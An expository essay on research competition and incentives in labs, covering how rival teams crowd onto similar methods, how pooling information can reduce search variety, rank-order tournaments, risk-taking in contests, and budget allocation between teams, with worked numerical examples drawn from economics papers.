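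Dasgupta and Maskin found the same bias in a more general model, in which two teams choose from a continuous range of projects. In one version, projects in the middle of the range are the most likely to succeed, and projects that lie closer together are more highly correlated. A team that chooses a project further from its rival's makes it more likely that one team succeeds where the other fails. Half of that benefit comes from cases where the rival succeeds alone, which the team ignores when it chooses. The two teams therefore choose projects that are too similar.

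The loss can be small. In the success-or-failure version of the model, suppose the middle project has a 50% chance of success and the chance falls, slowly at first, to 20% at either end of the range. A sponsor would choose two projects with about a 45% chance each and a correlation of 0.60 between their outcomes. Teams that split the prize when both succeed would choose projects with about a 49% chance each and a correlation of 0.86. Their choice lowers the chance of at least one success from 55% to 53%.

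In Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, the bias shrinks as a shared success becomes less valuable relative to a lone one, and it approaches zero as that relative value does. Splitting the prize evenly is therefore easier on the teams but worse for variety.

A winner's prize can also lead teams to choose approaches that are too risky. Dasgupta and Maskin give the example of a team whose rival will produce a result between 4 and 5, with every value equally likely. The team can choose a project with the same range or one that ranges from 3 to 6. If the winner receives the value of its own result, the wider range raises the team's expected reward by about 0.28. It raises the expected value of the better result by only about 0.22, and the difference is a loss to the rival. The team would therefore choose the riskier project even if it cost 0.25 more, which is more than the sponsor would gain from it.

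Researchers who choose between problems, not just methods, face a similar temptation. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) considers two researchers and two problems, one more valuable than the other. Suppose one researcher working alone on a problem solves it 50% of the time, and two working on the same problem solve it 75% of the time. Rivals both work on the more valuable problem if it is worth at least a third more than the other, but a planner would assign both to it only if it were worth at least twice as much as the other.

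In Hopenhayn and Squintani's account, the misallocation arises because nobody owns a problem before solving it. Rivals also move to the best problems too soon because they ignore the value of leaving a good problem for later. Inside one lab, the leader can give a team the sole right to work on a problem or method, and can decide that a problem should wait.

High technical risk can make rivals more likely to pursue the same target. *Market and Technical Risk in R&D* (Gerlach, Roende and Stahl, 2002) models firms that choose which part of a market to aim for. When failure is likely enough, a firm that succeeds will probably have the market to itself even if its rival pursued a similar project, so both firms aim for the most valuable part.

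### When rivalry adds variety

Rivalry can also lead teams to choose different approaches, as Letina (2016) showed for competing firms in *The road not taken*. In this model, exactly one approach is right, each is equally likely to be the right one, and they differ only in cost. There are no patents, so every firm that developed the right approach gets the innovation, and the firms then compete in the product market.

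Suppose there are 100 possible approaches and two firms. With the old technology, each firm earns $300 million. If one firm innovates, it earns $1 billion and the other earns nothing. If both innovate, each earns $500 million. An approach that the rival isn't developing has a 1% chance of raising a firm's profit from $300 million to $1 billion, so it is worth $7 million. An approach that the rival is developing has a 1% chance of raising the firm's profit from nothing to $500 million, so it is worth $5 million. Both firms develop the approaches that cost less than $5 million, one firm develops those that cost between $5 million and $7 million, and neither develops the rest.

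Now suppose competition becomes fiercer, so that each firm earns $100 million when both have the old technology and $200 million when both have the new one. An approach is now worth $9 million if the rival ignores it and $2 million if the rival is developing it. Together, the firms try more approaches and duplicate fewer.

Letina proved that this holds generally in the model. Fiercer competition among a fixed number of firms adds variety and reduces duplication, but a merger tends to reduce both because it leaves fewer firms. The US Department of Justice raised a concern about variety when it blocked the merger of the weapons makers Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman in 1998. The merger would have left the Pentagon with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three, and officials feared this would narrow the range of approaches.

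Teams spread out across different approaches when succeeding alone is much more rewarding than succeeding together, and otherwise they crowd into the same ones. Both Letina's result and the crowding result depend on this difference in rewards. In Letina's model, competition in the product market makes shared success unattractive. Teams inside a lab do not sell competing products, so the leader would have to use the reward scheme to make shared success less attractive. The leader also has less reason to tolerate duplication than society does in Letina's model, where duplication lowers prices for customers.

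A single sponsor can instead choose the whole set of approaches itself. *Research Joint Ventures* (Brunner, Letina and Schmutzler, 2024) extended Letina's model to two firms that pool their research budgets. The joint venture doesn't pay for any approach twice, so it can spend the savings on approaches that neither firm would have tried. It may be more likely to succeed while spending less in total.

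But the venture may also keep the savings. If the firms compete fiercely in the product market, each has less to gain from an innovation that both will own. Pooling then raises the chance of success only if outside funding is expensive enough. Brunner and colleagues note that the budget could also represent researchers' time or a laboratory's capacity, which makes the model similar to the case of teams that share computing power. A lab leader who wants the result for its own sake has less reason to cut back on research after removing duplicates.

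Rivalry doesn't always distort the choice of method. In *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, Das and Klein (2020) analyze two firms racing for a breakthrough, each choosing over time between a traditional method and a new one that may or may not be good. The rivals make the choices that maximize their joint payoff, but only if they are equally able to exploit a good new method.

### When better information makes the search worse

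Having teams share what they know to prevent duplication can backfire, as Nakajima (2026) shows with a small model in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*. One of 16 boxes contains a prize. Eight searchers can each open one box, and each receives a separate clue that names the right box 20% of the time. A wrong clue is equally likely to name any of the other 15 boxes.

If the eight searchers pool their clues, the box that the most clues point to is the right one 38% of the time, nearly twice the accuracy of a single clue. But if they all open that box, the group has made only one attempt, so its chance of finding the prize is also 38%. If each searcher followed their own clue instead, the group would find the prize 83% of the time, because it would fail only when all eight clues were wrong.

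| Arrangement | Chance of finding the prize | Different boxes opened, on average |
|---|---|---|
| All open the box with the most clues | 38% | 1.0 |
| A coordinator ignores the clues and assigns eight different boxes | 50% | 8.0 |
| Each sees all the clues, chooses a box, and splits the prize with anyone else who finds it | 60% | 2.7 |
| Each follows its own clue | 83% | 6.2 |
| A coordinator sees all the clues and assigns the eight likeliest boxes | 86% | 8.0 |

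The harm comes from using a ranking of boxes to send everyone to the same box, not from pooling the clues. The coordinator in the last row uses the same pooled clues as the searchers in the first row, and needs only seven attempts to match eight searchers who follow their own clues.

Partial agreement causes part of the same loss. If one searcher abandons its own clue for the group's favorite box, the chance of finding the prize falls from 83% to 79%. If four do so, it falls to 64%. At least one clue already points to the favorite, so a searcher who switches to it adds no new box to those being searched and may remove one.

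The third row shows the crowding problem again, with more rivals. Nakajima assumes that the searchers can't divide the boxes among themselves, so each chooses at random, using the same odds as the others. They open different boxes often enough to do better than under full agreement, but they favor the most likely boxes so heavily that they do worse than searchers who never saw each other's clues.

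### Copying

Searchers who follow their own clues do well only because their clues are independent. In a second version of the model, each searcher has some probability of repeating a common clue instead of getting a new one, and nobody can see who is copying. The searchers name 6.2 different boxes on average when nobody copies, but only 1.4 when each has a 95% chance of copying.

| Chance that each searcher copies | Each follows its own clue | Searchers split the prize | Coordinator assigns boxes |
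|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 60% | 86% |
| 50% | 66% | 55% | 77% |
| 80% | 42% | 43% | 66% |
| 95% | 26% | 38% | 60% |

Coordination adds only three percentage points when the clues are independent, but 34 when the searchers almost always copy. At that level of copying, a coordinator with two attempts can match eight searchers who follow their clues. The prize-splitting contest does much worse than separate searching when copying is rare, but does better once the chance of copying reaches about 79%.

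Copying also makes agreement less informative. Suppose each searcher has a 40% chance of copying, and six clues name one box while two name another. Nakajima calculates that the box with two clues is more likely to be the right one, because the six may trace back to one mistaken source. A leader who ranks methods by counting votes could therefore get the order wrong. The risk is greatest where everyone reads the same papers or, as Nakajima suggests, where AI agents rely on the same model.

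### Rewards that pay for a lone success

A leader who knows enough can assign the boxes. If the searchers choose for themselves, Nakajima proposes paying a searcher only if it alone opened the right box. The expected reward for opening a box then equals what that searcher adds to the group's chance of success. Two searchers who choose the same box earn nothing, so each gains by moving to a box no one else has chosen. If nobody randomizes, the only stable outcome is for the eight searchers to cover the eight boxes most likely to be right.

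In the earlier example with methods A and B, this rule would lead one team to choose B, because a 20% chance of the prize is better than no chance. The rule is an extreme version of the principle in Dasgupta and Maskin's formula, because it pays nothing for a shared success.

In a real lab, the rule could force a leader to refuse payment for a genuine discovery because teams had unknowingly chosen the same approach. Nobody would want to repeat a colleague's work to confirm it. A team that cares about its rank could also deny a rival its prize by copying its approach. A leader could avoid some of these problems by asking each team to register its approach in advance and paying separately for confirmation.

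Nakajima's results come from a toy model with exactly one prize, where every box takes the same resources to open and one attempt settles whether a box contains the prize. All the searchers act at once, so nobody learns from an earlier failure. In a lab, two attempts at the same method may both be worthwhile, for example when one team makes a mistake. The paradox also weakens when there is plenty of evidence about the leading candidate. If the pooled clues were right 95% of the time, having everyone follow them would do little harm. The model is most relevant to early research, where even the best idea will probably fail.

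### Hidden failures

Assigning teams different approaches at the start doesn't prevent later duplication, because teams change direction when an approach fails. In Akcigit and Liu's model, a firm that hits a dead end switches to a safer project and hides the failure, because a rival that learned of it would switch too. They find that firms strictly prefer to hide dead ends unless the safer project is worthless, in which case hiding brings no advantage.

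Hiding failures also changes what a rival infers from silence. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of being good, and Team B has a 50% chance of having finished its tests. Team B would announce a success but hide a failure, so it would stay silent half the time if the method were good and always if it were bad. If Team A hears nothing, its estimate that the method is good therefore falls from 60% to 43%, and it may abandon a good method without any bad result of its own. If Team B also reported failures, silence would mean only that it had not finished, and Team A's estimate would stay at 60%. When firms switch early like this in Akcigit and Liu's model, the one that makes discoveries more slowly switches first.

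Akcigit and Liu propose that a third party collect money from both firms at the start and pay whichever firm reveals a dead end. With the right payments, the firms report failures as soon as they find them. Rival firms need an outside body for this, but a lab leader already controls the budget and can reward a well-documented failure directly. The leader would have to check these reports, because a team could otherwise collect the reward by giving up too early.

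The model also assumes that neither firm can see what the other is working on, and that a firm cannot return to a project it has left. Neither assumption fits a lab well, because a leader who allocates computing power will often notice when a team stops using it for its original method, and can send the team back. The leader may still not know what the team has learned.

Akcigit and Liu cite the Polymath Project as an example of sharing failures openly. The mathematician Timothy Gowers invited anyone to work on an unsolved problem on a public blog. The 27 contributors posted more than 800 mathematical comments, including many wrong turns, so they could all see which ideas had already failed. They solved a generalization of the problem in 37 days. Andrew Wiles, by contrast, worked in secret for eight years on Fermat's Last Theorem. The two problems were very different, so the difference in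 time is weak evidence about openness in general.

### Announcing success or hiding it

A leader who learns that one team has succeeded must decide whether to tell the other. In Halac, Kartik and Liu's model of contests, hiding successes can benefit the leader, but only if all the teams that succeed share the prize.

Two teams can work for up to two periods on a method that has a 50% chance of being feasible. If it is feasible, a team has a 50% chance of succeeding in each period it works. Each period of work costs a team $1 million worth of effort. The leader wants a team that fails in the first period to try again in the second, unless it has heard that its rival succeeded.

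| Rule | Smallest prize that keeps the teams working |
|---|---|
| Announce successes, first winner takes all | $13.3 million |
| Announce successes, all winners share equally | $13.3 million |
| Hide successes, first winner takes all | $16.0 million |
| Hide successes, all winners share equally | $9.6 million |

If the leader announces successes, a team that fails and hears nothing knows that its rival failed too, and its estimate of the chance that the method is feasible drops from 50% to 20%. If the leader hides successes, the team knows only about its own failure, and its estimate drops to 33%. The team is then more hopeful about the method, but under a winner-takes-all rule it also worries that its rival has already won the prize. Sharing the prize removes most of that worry, because a late success still earns half.

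In the contest model, contestants bear the cost of their own effort. In a lab, the sponsor also pays for the computing power, so hiding a success means paying for work the lab no longer needs. In this example, one team works through the second period a quarter of the time after the other has succeeded. The smaller prize saves the leader $1.75 million on average, but the duplicated work costs more than that if a period of computing power costs more than $7 million per team. Hiding a success also stops the lab from using it openly before the deadline. A lab with expensive computing therefore has a stronger case for announcing successes than an outside contest organizer.

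### When one team is likelier to finish than two rivals

More teams normally mean a better chance of success, but rivals may also give up sooner. Song and Zhao (2018), in *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure*, study two firms working on a two-stage project. The first stage is expensive to work on and may be impossible, while the second is routine. A firm that solves the first stage can disclose its solution for a reward, allowing its rival to start on the second stage, or keep the solution secret and work on the second stage alone.

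In equilibrium, a firm that solves the first stage early discloses its solution at once, because its rival might otherwise solve the stage too and claim half the reward. A firm that solves it late hides the solution and hopes that its rival will quit. A firm that goes long enough without solving it gives up.

In Song and Zhao's numerical example, the first stage has an 80% chance of being solvable. A firm working on a solvable stage solves it in one unit of time on average. The two stages together are worth 1.2, and work on the first costs 0.8 per unit of time. A single firm gives up after 0.69 units. Each of two rivals gives up after 0.29, so together they put in 0.59. The chance that somebody solves the first stage is 40% with one firm and 36% with two.

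The rivals quit early because each fears that the other has already succeeded in secret. A firm with that fear can expect only half of the total reward. Even if the stage is solvable, that comes to 0.6 per unit of time, which is less than its costs of 0.8. Song and Zhao prove that a single firm is more likely to succeed whenever half the total reward, multiplied by the rate of success on a solvable stage, is less than the cost of research.

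If research is cheaper than that, the comparison reverses. A firm that cannot see its rival's successes has less reason to take a lack of news as a sign that the stage is impossible, so it persists for longer. When the cost in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.2, two rivals have a 76.3% chance of solving the first stage, compared with 76.0% for a single firm. The effect on the chance of success is small in both directions, and the two rivals are still faster. By the time they would give up in the high-cost case, the rivals have a 36% chance of having succeeded, compared with only 20% for a single firm at that point.

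The result depends on each firm paying for its own research and deciding when to quit. A lab leader, by contrast, pays for both teams and can keep them going. If the leader hears of a success as soon as it happens, two teams that each work for 0.35 units of time together have the same 40% chance of success as one team that works for 0.69. Apart from set-up, their expected cost is also the same, and they finish in half the time. The leader can keep a team assigned to the problem for that long, but the team still decides how hard to work.

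## How a contest for rank produces effort

A sponsor that can't see how hard a team works can reward the team for beating another. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, modeled how much effort such a contest produces, and many later models build on theirs.

### Two contestants and one promotion

Suppose the heads of Team A and Team B are competing for one promotion. Each person's output is effort plus luck, where luck averages zero and is independent between the two. Whoever has the higher output wins, however narrow the margin. The prize spread is W.

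Write a and b for the two efforts. A wins if a − b is larger than B's luck minus A's luck. Let G(x) be the probability that this luck difference is below x, and let g(x) be its density, the rate at which G rises at x. A's chance of winning is then G(a − b), and A's expected reward after the cost of effort C(a) is

loser's prize + W × G(a − b) − C(a).

A little more effort raises A's chance of winning at the rate g(a − b), so A keeps working harder until the marginal cost of effort, C′(a), equals W × g(a − b). B makes the same calculation. Since the two have the same costs and the same kind of luck, they choose the same effort in equilibrium, which makes a − b zero. Each therefore works until

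C′(effort) = W × g(0).

The term g(0) measures how likely the two contestants are to have almost equal luck. Extra effort changes the winner only in a close race, so it raises a contestant's chance of winning most when close races are common.

Suppose that effort e costs a contestant e²/2 thousand dollars, so its marginal cost is e thousand dollars per unit. The prize spread is $100,000, and each contestant's luck follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 units of output. The difference between two contestants' luck then has a standard deviation of about 14.1, and its density at zero, g(0), is about 0.028. One more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, which is worth about $2,800, so each contestant chooses an effort of about 2.8. If the standard deviation of luck is 5 instead of 10, g(0) doubles and effort rises to about 5.6.

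Each contestant still wins half the time, because equal efforts cancel out, but each puts in about $4,000 worth of effort in the noisy contest and about $16,000 worth in the more precise one. Raising both prizes by $20,000 would make more people want to enter, but it wouldn't change anyone's effort, because the spread between the prizes would stay the same.

The formula fails when there is too little luck. With a standard deviation of 2, it gives an effort of 14.1, which would cost each contestant about $99,500 for an even chance at $100,000, so either would do better by making no effort. The only equilibria then involve contestants choosing their effort at random. Nalebuff and Stiglitz (1983), in *Prizes and incentives*, solved an extreme case with no luck. Two contestants came fairly close to the best achievable outcome, but in a larger field, competition eliminated everything contestants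 could have gained from taking part.

O'Keeffe and colleagues concluded from the same equation that a sponsor can get a given level of effort from a small prize spread with precise measurement or a large one with rough measurement. If the prize is a top job whose value the sponsor can't easily change, very close monitoring may produce too much effort, and occasional spot checks may work better than frequent ones.

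### Why a sponsor might pay for rank

The sponsor could instead pay for output directly. Suppose each unit of output is worth $5,000 to the sponsor. A payment of $5,000 per unit leads each person to choose an effort of 5, where the marginal cost of effort equals its value. A tournament can produce the same effort, but with a standard deviation of 10, the prize spread has to be about $177,000.

Lazear and Rosen showed that the two schemes are equally efficient when contestants are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average reward. In their model, each contestant in effect pays an entrance fee, and the winner takes both fees. In the example, expected output is worth $25,000 per person. If competition for staff brings average pay to that amount, the winner receives about $114,000 and the loser must pay about $64,000.

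Few labs could make the loser pay. A lab that sets the loser's prize at zero has to fund the whole $177,000 spread to get $50,000 worth of output from the two contestants. Bonuses were expensive for the same reason when a sponsor couldn't fine a failing team. The equivalence also doesn't hold when people dislike risk. In Lazear and Rosen's examples, either scheme could then be better, depending on people's attitudes to risk, their other income and the amount of luck.

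One of the stronger reasons to use a contest is that a sponsor may be able to tell which of two people did better without being able to measure either one's output. Lazear and Rosen contrasted salespeople, whose output is easy to count, with corporate executives, whose effect on profits is hard to measure. Their theory also explains why a vice-president's salary might triple on the day of promotion to president. The vice-president's skills don't triple that day, but the president's salary motivates everyone who hopes to get the job.

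### Luck that affects everyone

A contest also removes the effect of shared luck on the contestants' rewards. If a faulty computing cluster reduces each team's output by 20 units, their ranking stays the same. A sponsor that pays for absolute results would pay both teams less because of the fault.

Suppose the sponsor instead offers $100,000 to anyone whose output beats a fixed standard, set at the output the sponsor expects. The table uses the earlier cost of effort and a standard deviation of 10 for each person's own luck.

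| Standard deviation of shared luck | Effort under a fixed standard | Effort in a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

Without shared luck, a fixed standard produces more effort than a contest, because the result of a contest depends on the rival's luck as well as the contestant's own. The contest produces more effort only when shared luck varies more than individual luck.

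Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, found the same tradeoff when the sponsor can choose any individual contract and contestants dislike risk. The best set of individual contracts beats the best tournament if there is no shared luck, but the tournament is better if shared luck varies enough. The tournament is also better when there are enough contestants, because rank in a large group shows very accurately how well a person did apart from shared luck. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Roe (2003) likewise found that people were generally better off under fixed standards unless shared luck had a substantial effect.

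In Green and Stokey's model, shared luck adds the same amount to everyone's output. Nalebuff and Stiglitz considered conditions that change how much a given effort produces. When a new tool makes research easier, all the contestants work harder for the same prizes, and the sponsor doesn't have to renegotiate a rate of pay. They compared this to grading on a curve, which works even if the teacher doesn't know in advance how hard the test is.

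Teams that do similar work share more of the same good and bad luck, so a lab that assigns its teams different approaches to avoid duplication loses some of the benefit of ranking them.

### When one team is ahead from the start

Now suppose the teams are unequal because Team A has better code, which would put it 10 or 20 units ahead if both worked equally hard. Extra effort changes who wins only if luck nearly cancels that lead, so each team works until the marginal cost of effort equals W × g(lead).

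| Team A's lead | Effort by each, luck of 10 | Effort by each, luck of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

Both teams slacken when one is ahead, the leader because it will probably win anyway and the other because it will probably lose. With a lead of 20, precise measurement reduces effort further because it leaves almost no chance of an upset. Nalebuff and Stiglitz warned that if one contestant is sure to lose, nobody has an incentive to work hard.

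Handicaps can restore the incentive. If the lab's leader subtracts 20 from Team A's score, the contest is even again. Lazear and Rosen calculated that when abilities differ only slightly, contestants are content to compete against people of different ability if the handicap covers half the gap. A lab could get a similar effect by judging each team on its improvement from its starting point. But it should choose a method by its actual performance, since a handicap can give the promotion to the team with the worse method.

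Economists disagree about how general this slackening is. The example gives Team A a head start. Suppose instead that the teams start level, but A's cost of effort is halved and B's rises by half. With luck set at 10, A's effort is then about 5.5 and B's is about 1.8. B is discouraged, but total effort is 7.3, compared with 5.6 for two equal teams.

Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*, concluded that there is no robust theoretical foundation for the claim that inequality lowers effort, at least in contests where everyone chooses effort once. But Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, found robust effects of collective discouragement and of disparity between contestants in a large family of models that includes the standard tournament.

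Evidence on the weaker contestant is more consistent. In an experiment, March and Sahm (2016), *Asymmetric Discouragement in Asymmetric Contests*, found that people put in less effort against a stronger opponent but did not reduce their effort against a weaker one. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025), a study of 16,846 software developers in programming contests, found that facing familiar rivals improved performance on average but worsened it for less skilled developers.

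### How many rivals

Adding rivals changes the calculation because a contestant has to beat the luckiest of the others. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, showed that the effect depends on the distribution of luck. Very large strokes of luck are extremely rare under a bell curve. They are still rare under a heavy-tailed distribution, but they happen often enough to decide large contests.

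The next table still assumes a single prize of $100,000. The heavy-tailed case uses a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of exceeding a large value falls by three quarters each time that value doubles. Its scale is set so that two contestants work as hard as they do under the bell curve.

| Contestants | Effort each, bell curve | Total effort, bell curve | Effort each, heavy tail | Total effort, heavy tail |
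|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.6 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 11.6 | 0.8 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 15.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

When luck follows a bell curve, each person in a large field puts in less effort than in a small one, but the group's total effort is higher. When luck has a heavy tail, ten contestants together put in about half as much effort as two, because one of many rivals will probably have a stroke of luck so enormous that no reasonable effort could overcome it.

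Ryvkin and Drugov note that innovation tends to produce heavy-tailed results, because most attempts fail and a few are breakthroughs. Additional attempts are also most valuable to the sponsor when results are heavy-tailed. A sponsor who wants many attempts at such a problem may need to fund them without making all the teams compete for one prize.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz found that penalizing the worst performer can motivate a large group better than rewarding the best. Someone who stops working gives up only a small chance of the top prize but becomes much more likely to finish last. But Nalebuff and Stiglitz also noted that people who finish last are often less able as well as unlucky, and may become demoralized and keep losing.

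### Choosing a riskier method

Contestants may choose how much their results depend on luck. *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking* (Hvide, 2002) models contestants who choose both their effort and the spread of their results. In the only equilibrium, they take too much risk and make little effort.

Suppose two equal teams each choose between a safe method, whose results have a standard deviation of 5, and a risky one, whose results have a standard deviation of 20. Both methods produce the same average result for a given effort. Each team sees the other's choice and then decides how hard to work for the $100,000 spread.

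| Methods chosen | Effort by each team | Each team's average gain after effort |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 5.6 | $34,100 |
| One safe, one risky | 1.9 | $48,100 |
| Both risky | 1.4 | $49,000 |

Each team gains by choosing the risky method, whatever the other team does. The risk makes the outcome depend less on effort, so both teams can work less and still have an even chance of winning. Both teams benefit at the sponsor's expense, unlike when they compete by working harder.

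In *Risk taking and effort provision in tournaments with overconfident players* (2025), contestants who overrate their own ability may choose less risk than rational ones. Each thinks it is the favorite, so it doesn't want luck to decide the result.

Hvide suggested giving the top prize to the contestant with the most moderate output, which can keep risk low and effort high. *Gambling in Contests* (2022) considers a "stop-loss" rule, which limits the gambles contestants can take. With a suitable limit, the sponsor can extract the maximum feasible effort.

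The freedom to take risks also changes which division of the prize money produces the most effort. In *Turning Up the Heat*, Fang, Noe and Strack (2020) studied equally able contestants for whom each extra unit of effort is harder than the last, and found that more unequal prizes always reduce effort. In *Choosing Your Own Luck*, Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin (2025) let contestants add any gamble that leaves their average output unchanged and doesn't push output below zero. Giving the winner the whole prize then produces the most effort on average, for a wide range of cost functions. Kim and colleagues compare ways of dividing the prize, while Hvide examines how much effort a tournament loses when contestants control risk, so their results are compatible.

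### Variable results and harmful ones

Riskier methods can suit a sponsor that needs only one good result. With the safe method, each team produces 5.6 units on average, and the better of the two results averages 8.5. With the risky method, the teams work a quarter as hard and average only 1.4 units each, but the better result averages 12.7. A sponsor that uses both teams' output would do much worse with the risky method, getting a total of 2.8 units instead of 11.3.

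Nalebuff and Stiglitz thought prizes would be especially useful in research because they encourage people to overcome their natural caution and try methods that might greatly shorten the time to a discovery. Kim and colleagues give the example of the Rainhill Trials of 1829, which the Liverpool and Manchester railway held to choose a locomotive. The *Cycloped* was fairly predictable because a horse powered it. The *Novelty* was the first tank locomotive and might have achieved unprecedented power or failed spectacularly. The winner, the *Rocket*, combined several recent innovations. The railway wanted the best design, so it could accept the failure of the others.

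That argument assumes the sponsor can discard a bad result without further loss. If a locomotive breaks down, the railway can buy another, but if it explodes, it may kill people. Suppose each team that uses the risky method has a 5% chance of causing an accident, and each accident is a loss to the sponsor equivalent to 100 units of output. The expected loss from two teams is 10 units, which reduces the value of the risky contest from 12.7 to 2.7, well below the 8.5 from the safe one. If accidents don't affect the ranking, the teams will still choose the risky method.

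A sponsor may therefore want wide variation in how well the methods work but strict limits on the damage they can do. Rank-based rewards don't distinguish between these two kinds of risk. *Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) links the same incentive to take risks to breakthroughs in research contests and to the collapse of hedge funds that made risky bets to climb a league table.

Variation is also a problem for a sponsor that uses the contest to find the most capable person. *Lowering the bar and limiting the field* (2020) argues that large rewards and long odds lead weaker contestants in particular to gamble, which makes the result a poorer guide to ability. *Risk taking in selection contests* (2003) finds that when contestants choose only how much risk to take, a smaller field can improve selection.

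### Does promotion fit research?

Lazear and Rosen were thinking of careers in which people invest in their skills over many years for a chance at a top job. Research has some of the features that make such a contest attractive: effort is hard to observe, output is hard to price, and the most senior jobs are few.

However, ranking research can be as hard as pricing it. If two teams try to reduce training costs, the leader can compare their savings. But if one reduces costs and the other makes models more reliable, the leader has to decide what each improvement is worth before ranking them, and the contest loses the advantage of needing only a simple comparison.

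Research results also arrive late, while promotions are usually decided on a set date, so the sponsor may have to rely on early assessments. The weapon programs Klein studied showed how unreliable early estimates can be. Suppose an early assessment adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 20 to each person's output, in addition to luck with a standard deviation of 10. In the original example, effort falls from 2.8 to about 1.3, and the sponsor would have to raise the spread from $100,000 to about $224,000 to restore it. People would also have a reason to work on whatever shows up in an early assessment, which may mean cutting corners.

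An early decision is also more likely to promote the wrong person. Suppose ability adds to output and varies between people with a standard deviation of 5, and everyone works equally hard. The more able of two people then wins about 65% of the time without the assessment error and about 57% with it.

Nalebuff and Stiglitz's proposal to require a clear margin of victory could help. Suppose the leader promotes someone only if that person is ahead by at least 10 units, and otherwise gives both people a reward halfway between the two prizes. With luck of 10 and no assessment error, effort falls by about a fifth, from 2.8 to 2.2. A winner emerges only 48% of the time, so the leader makes far fewer decisions based on small differences. This rule works for bonuses, but it is harder to apply to a job that somebody has to fill.

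Long projects create another problem, because teams often learn who is ahead before the contest ends. A team that falls 20 units behind halfway through is in the same position as one that started 20 units behind, and both it and its rival then have less reason to work hard. The organization's leader could hide interim results, but that would keep useful findings from the other team. The leader could instead hold several shorter contests, but would then have to rank less finished work.

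## Teams competing for budget

The contestants so far have been individuals, or teams that acted like individuals, competing for money or a job. Rivals in a lab are usually groups, and they often compete for next year's staff, equipment and computing power.

### Ten people and one prize

In the basic tournament, two people each chose an effort of 2.8 for a prize spread of $100,000. In the team version, a team of ten replaces each person. A team's output is the sum of its members' efforts plus the same luck as before, and the winning team splits the $100,000 equally.

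An extra unit of effort by one member still raises the team's chance of winning by about 2.8 percentage points, but that member now gains only $10,000 from a win. Each member therefore chooses an effort of 0.28, a tenth of the earlier level, and the ten together produce as much as one person did alone.

Paying $100,000 to every member of the winning team would restore the effort, at ten times the cost. But some prizes don't shrink when more people share them. If the leader continues a project, all ten members keep their work. If continuing it is worth $100,000 to each member, each chooses an effort of 2.8, and the team produces 28 units without any bonus. A reputation as the group that solved the problem works the same way, as long as outsiders credit every member.

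Some free riding remains, because each member ignores what a win is worth to the other nine. Members with good offers elsewhere also have a weak motive to work for the win, because they lose little if the project closes.

*Prize Sharing in Collective Contests* (2011) analyzes groups that choose their own rules for dividing a prize. A larger group is always more likely to win, unless the prize is purely private, like cash. The group less likely to win chooses the rule that gives its members stronger incentives.

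Free riding is also less of a problem when the work depends on every member. Fleckinger and colleagues describe an extreme case in which every member's contribution is essential, so anyone who slacks puts the whole result at risk. In that case, effort does not have to fall at all.

### Picking winners

A sponsor that controls several projects can move money between them. Stein (1997), in *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources*, called this "winner-picking" and argued that a company's head office can create value this way even if it can't raise more money from outside. A bank that lends to two projects can't move money between them, because it doesn't control them.

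Suppose a lab has $20 million for two teams. Spending x million dollars on method A produces 12√x million dollars of value, and spending the same amount on method B produces 6√x million. Each extra dollar spent on either method adds less value than the one before.

| Money for A ($ million) | Money for B ($ million) | Total value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 56.9 |
| 16 | 4 | 60.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 53.7 |
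| 4 | 16 | 48.0 |

The best plan gives A $16 million, because at that point the next dollar would add $1.50 to either project. A leader who knows only that A is better and gives it the whole budget does worse than one who splits the budget evenly. So the leader has to know how much more each team would produce with a little more money, and that is harder to judge than which team is ahead.

The leader also has to know how reliable the ranking is. A leader who always gives $16 million to the favorite needs to pick the better method about 74% of the time to beat an even split. If the favorite is the better method only 60% of the time, the leader should give it about $11.3 million, which gains an average of only about $0.1 million over an even split.

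Stein's model implies that winner-picking may work better when the head office oversees a small, focused set of projects. Similar projects are easier to compare, and the head office needs to know only their relative merits to divide a fixed budget. *A Q Theory of Internal Capital Markets*, by Dai, Giroud and colleagues, presents a more recent model in which a firm should consider the riskiness of its divisions as well as their productivity.

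Moving money to the right project can do harm if it weakens managers' motive to earn that money. *Reallocation of corporate resources and managerial incentives in internal capital markets* (Brusco and Panunzi, 2005) models two divisions that first earn money and then invest it. Their managers want to run large, productive divisions. The head office learns which division has the better prospects and gives it everything that both have earned.

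Suppose the better project returns $3 for each dollar invested and the worse one $1.50, and either division is equally likely to have the better one. If managers always keep their division's earnings, they expect each dollar to become $2.25. Under winner-picking, they have a 50% chance of $3 and a 50% chance of nothing, or $1.50 on average, so in the model they work a third less hard. Winner-picking raises the average return by a third but leaves a third less money to invest, so the firm ends up with 11% less than if it had left the divisions alone. With equal odds, winner-picking leaves the firm better off only if the better project returns more than about 2.4 times as much as the worse one.

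Research teams rarely earn their own revenue, but a team that learns to run its experiments with half the computing power faces the same problem if the leader gives the other half to a rival.

Brusco and Panunzi assume that managers can't affect their division's prospects. If they can, competing for funds may make them work harder to develop good projects. *Incentives in Internal Capital Markets* (Inderst and Laux, 2005) studies that case and finds that competition is certain to help only if the divisions have equal resources and equal potential. Otherwise managers may put in less effort, and the firm may lose value even though the head office allocates money efficiently.

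### Lobbying for the budget

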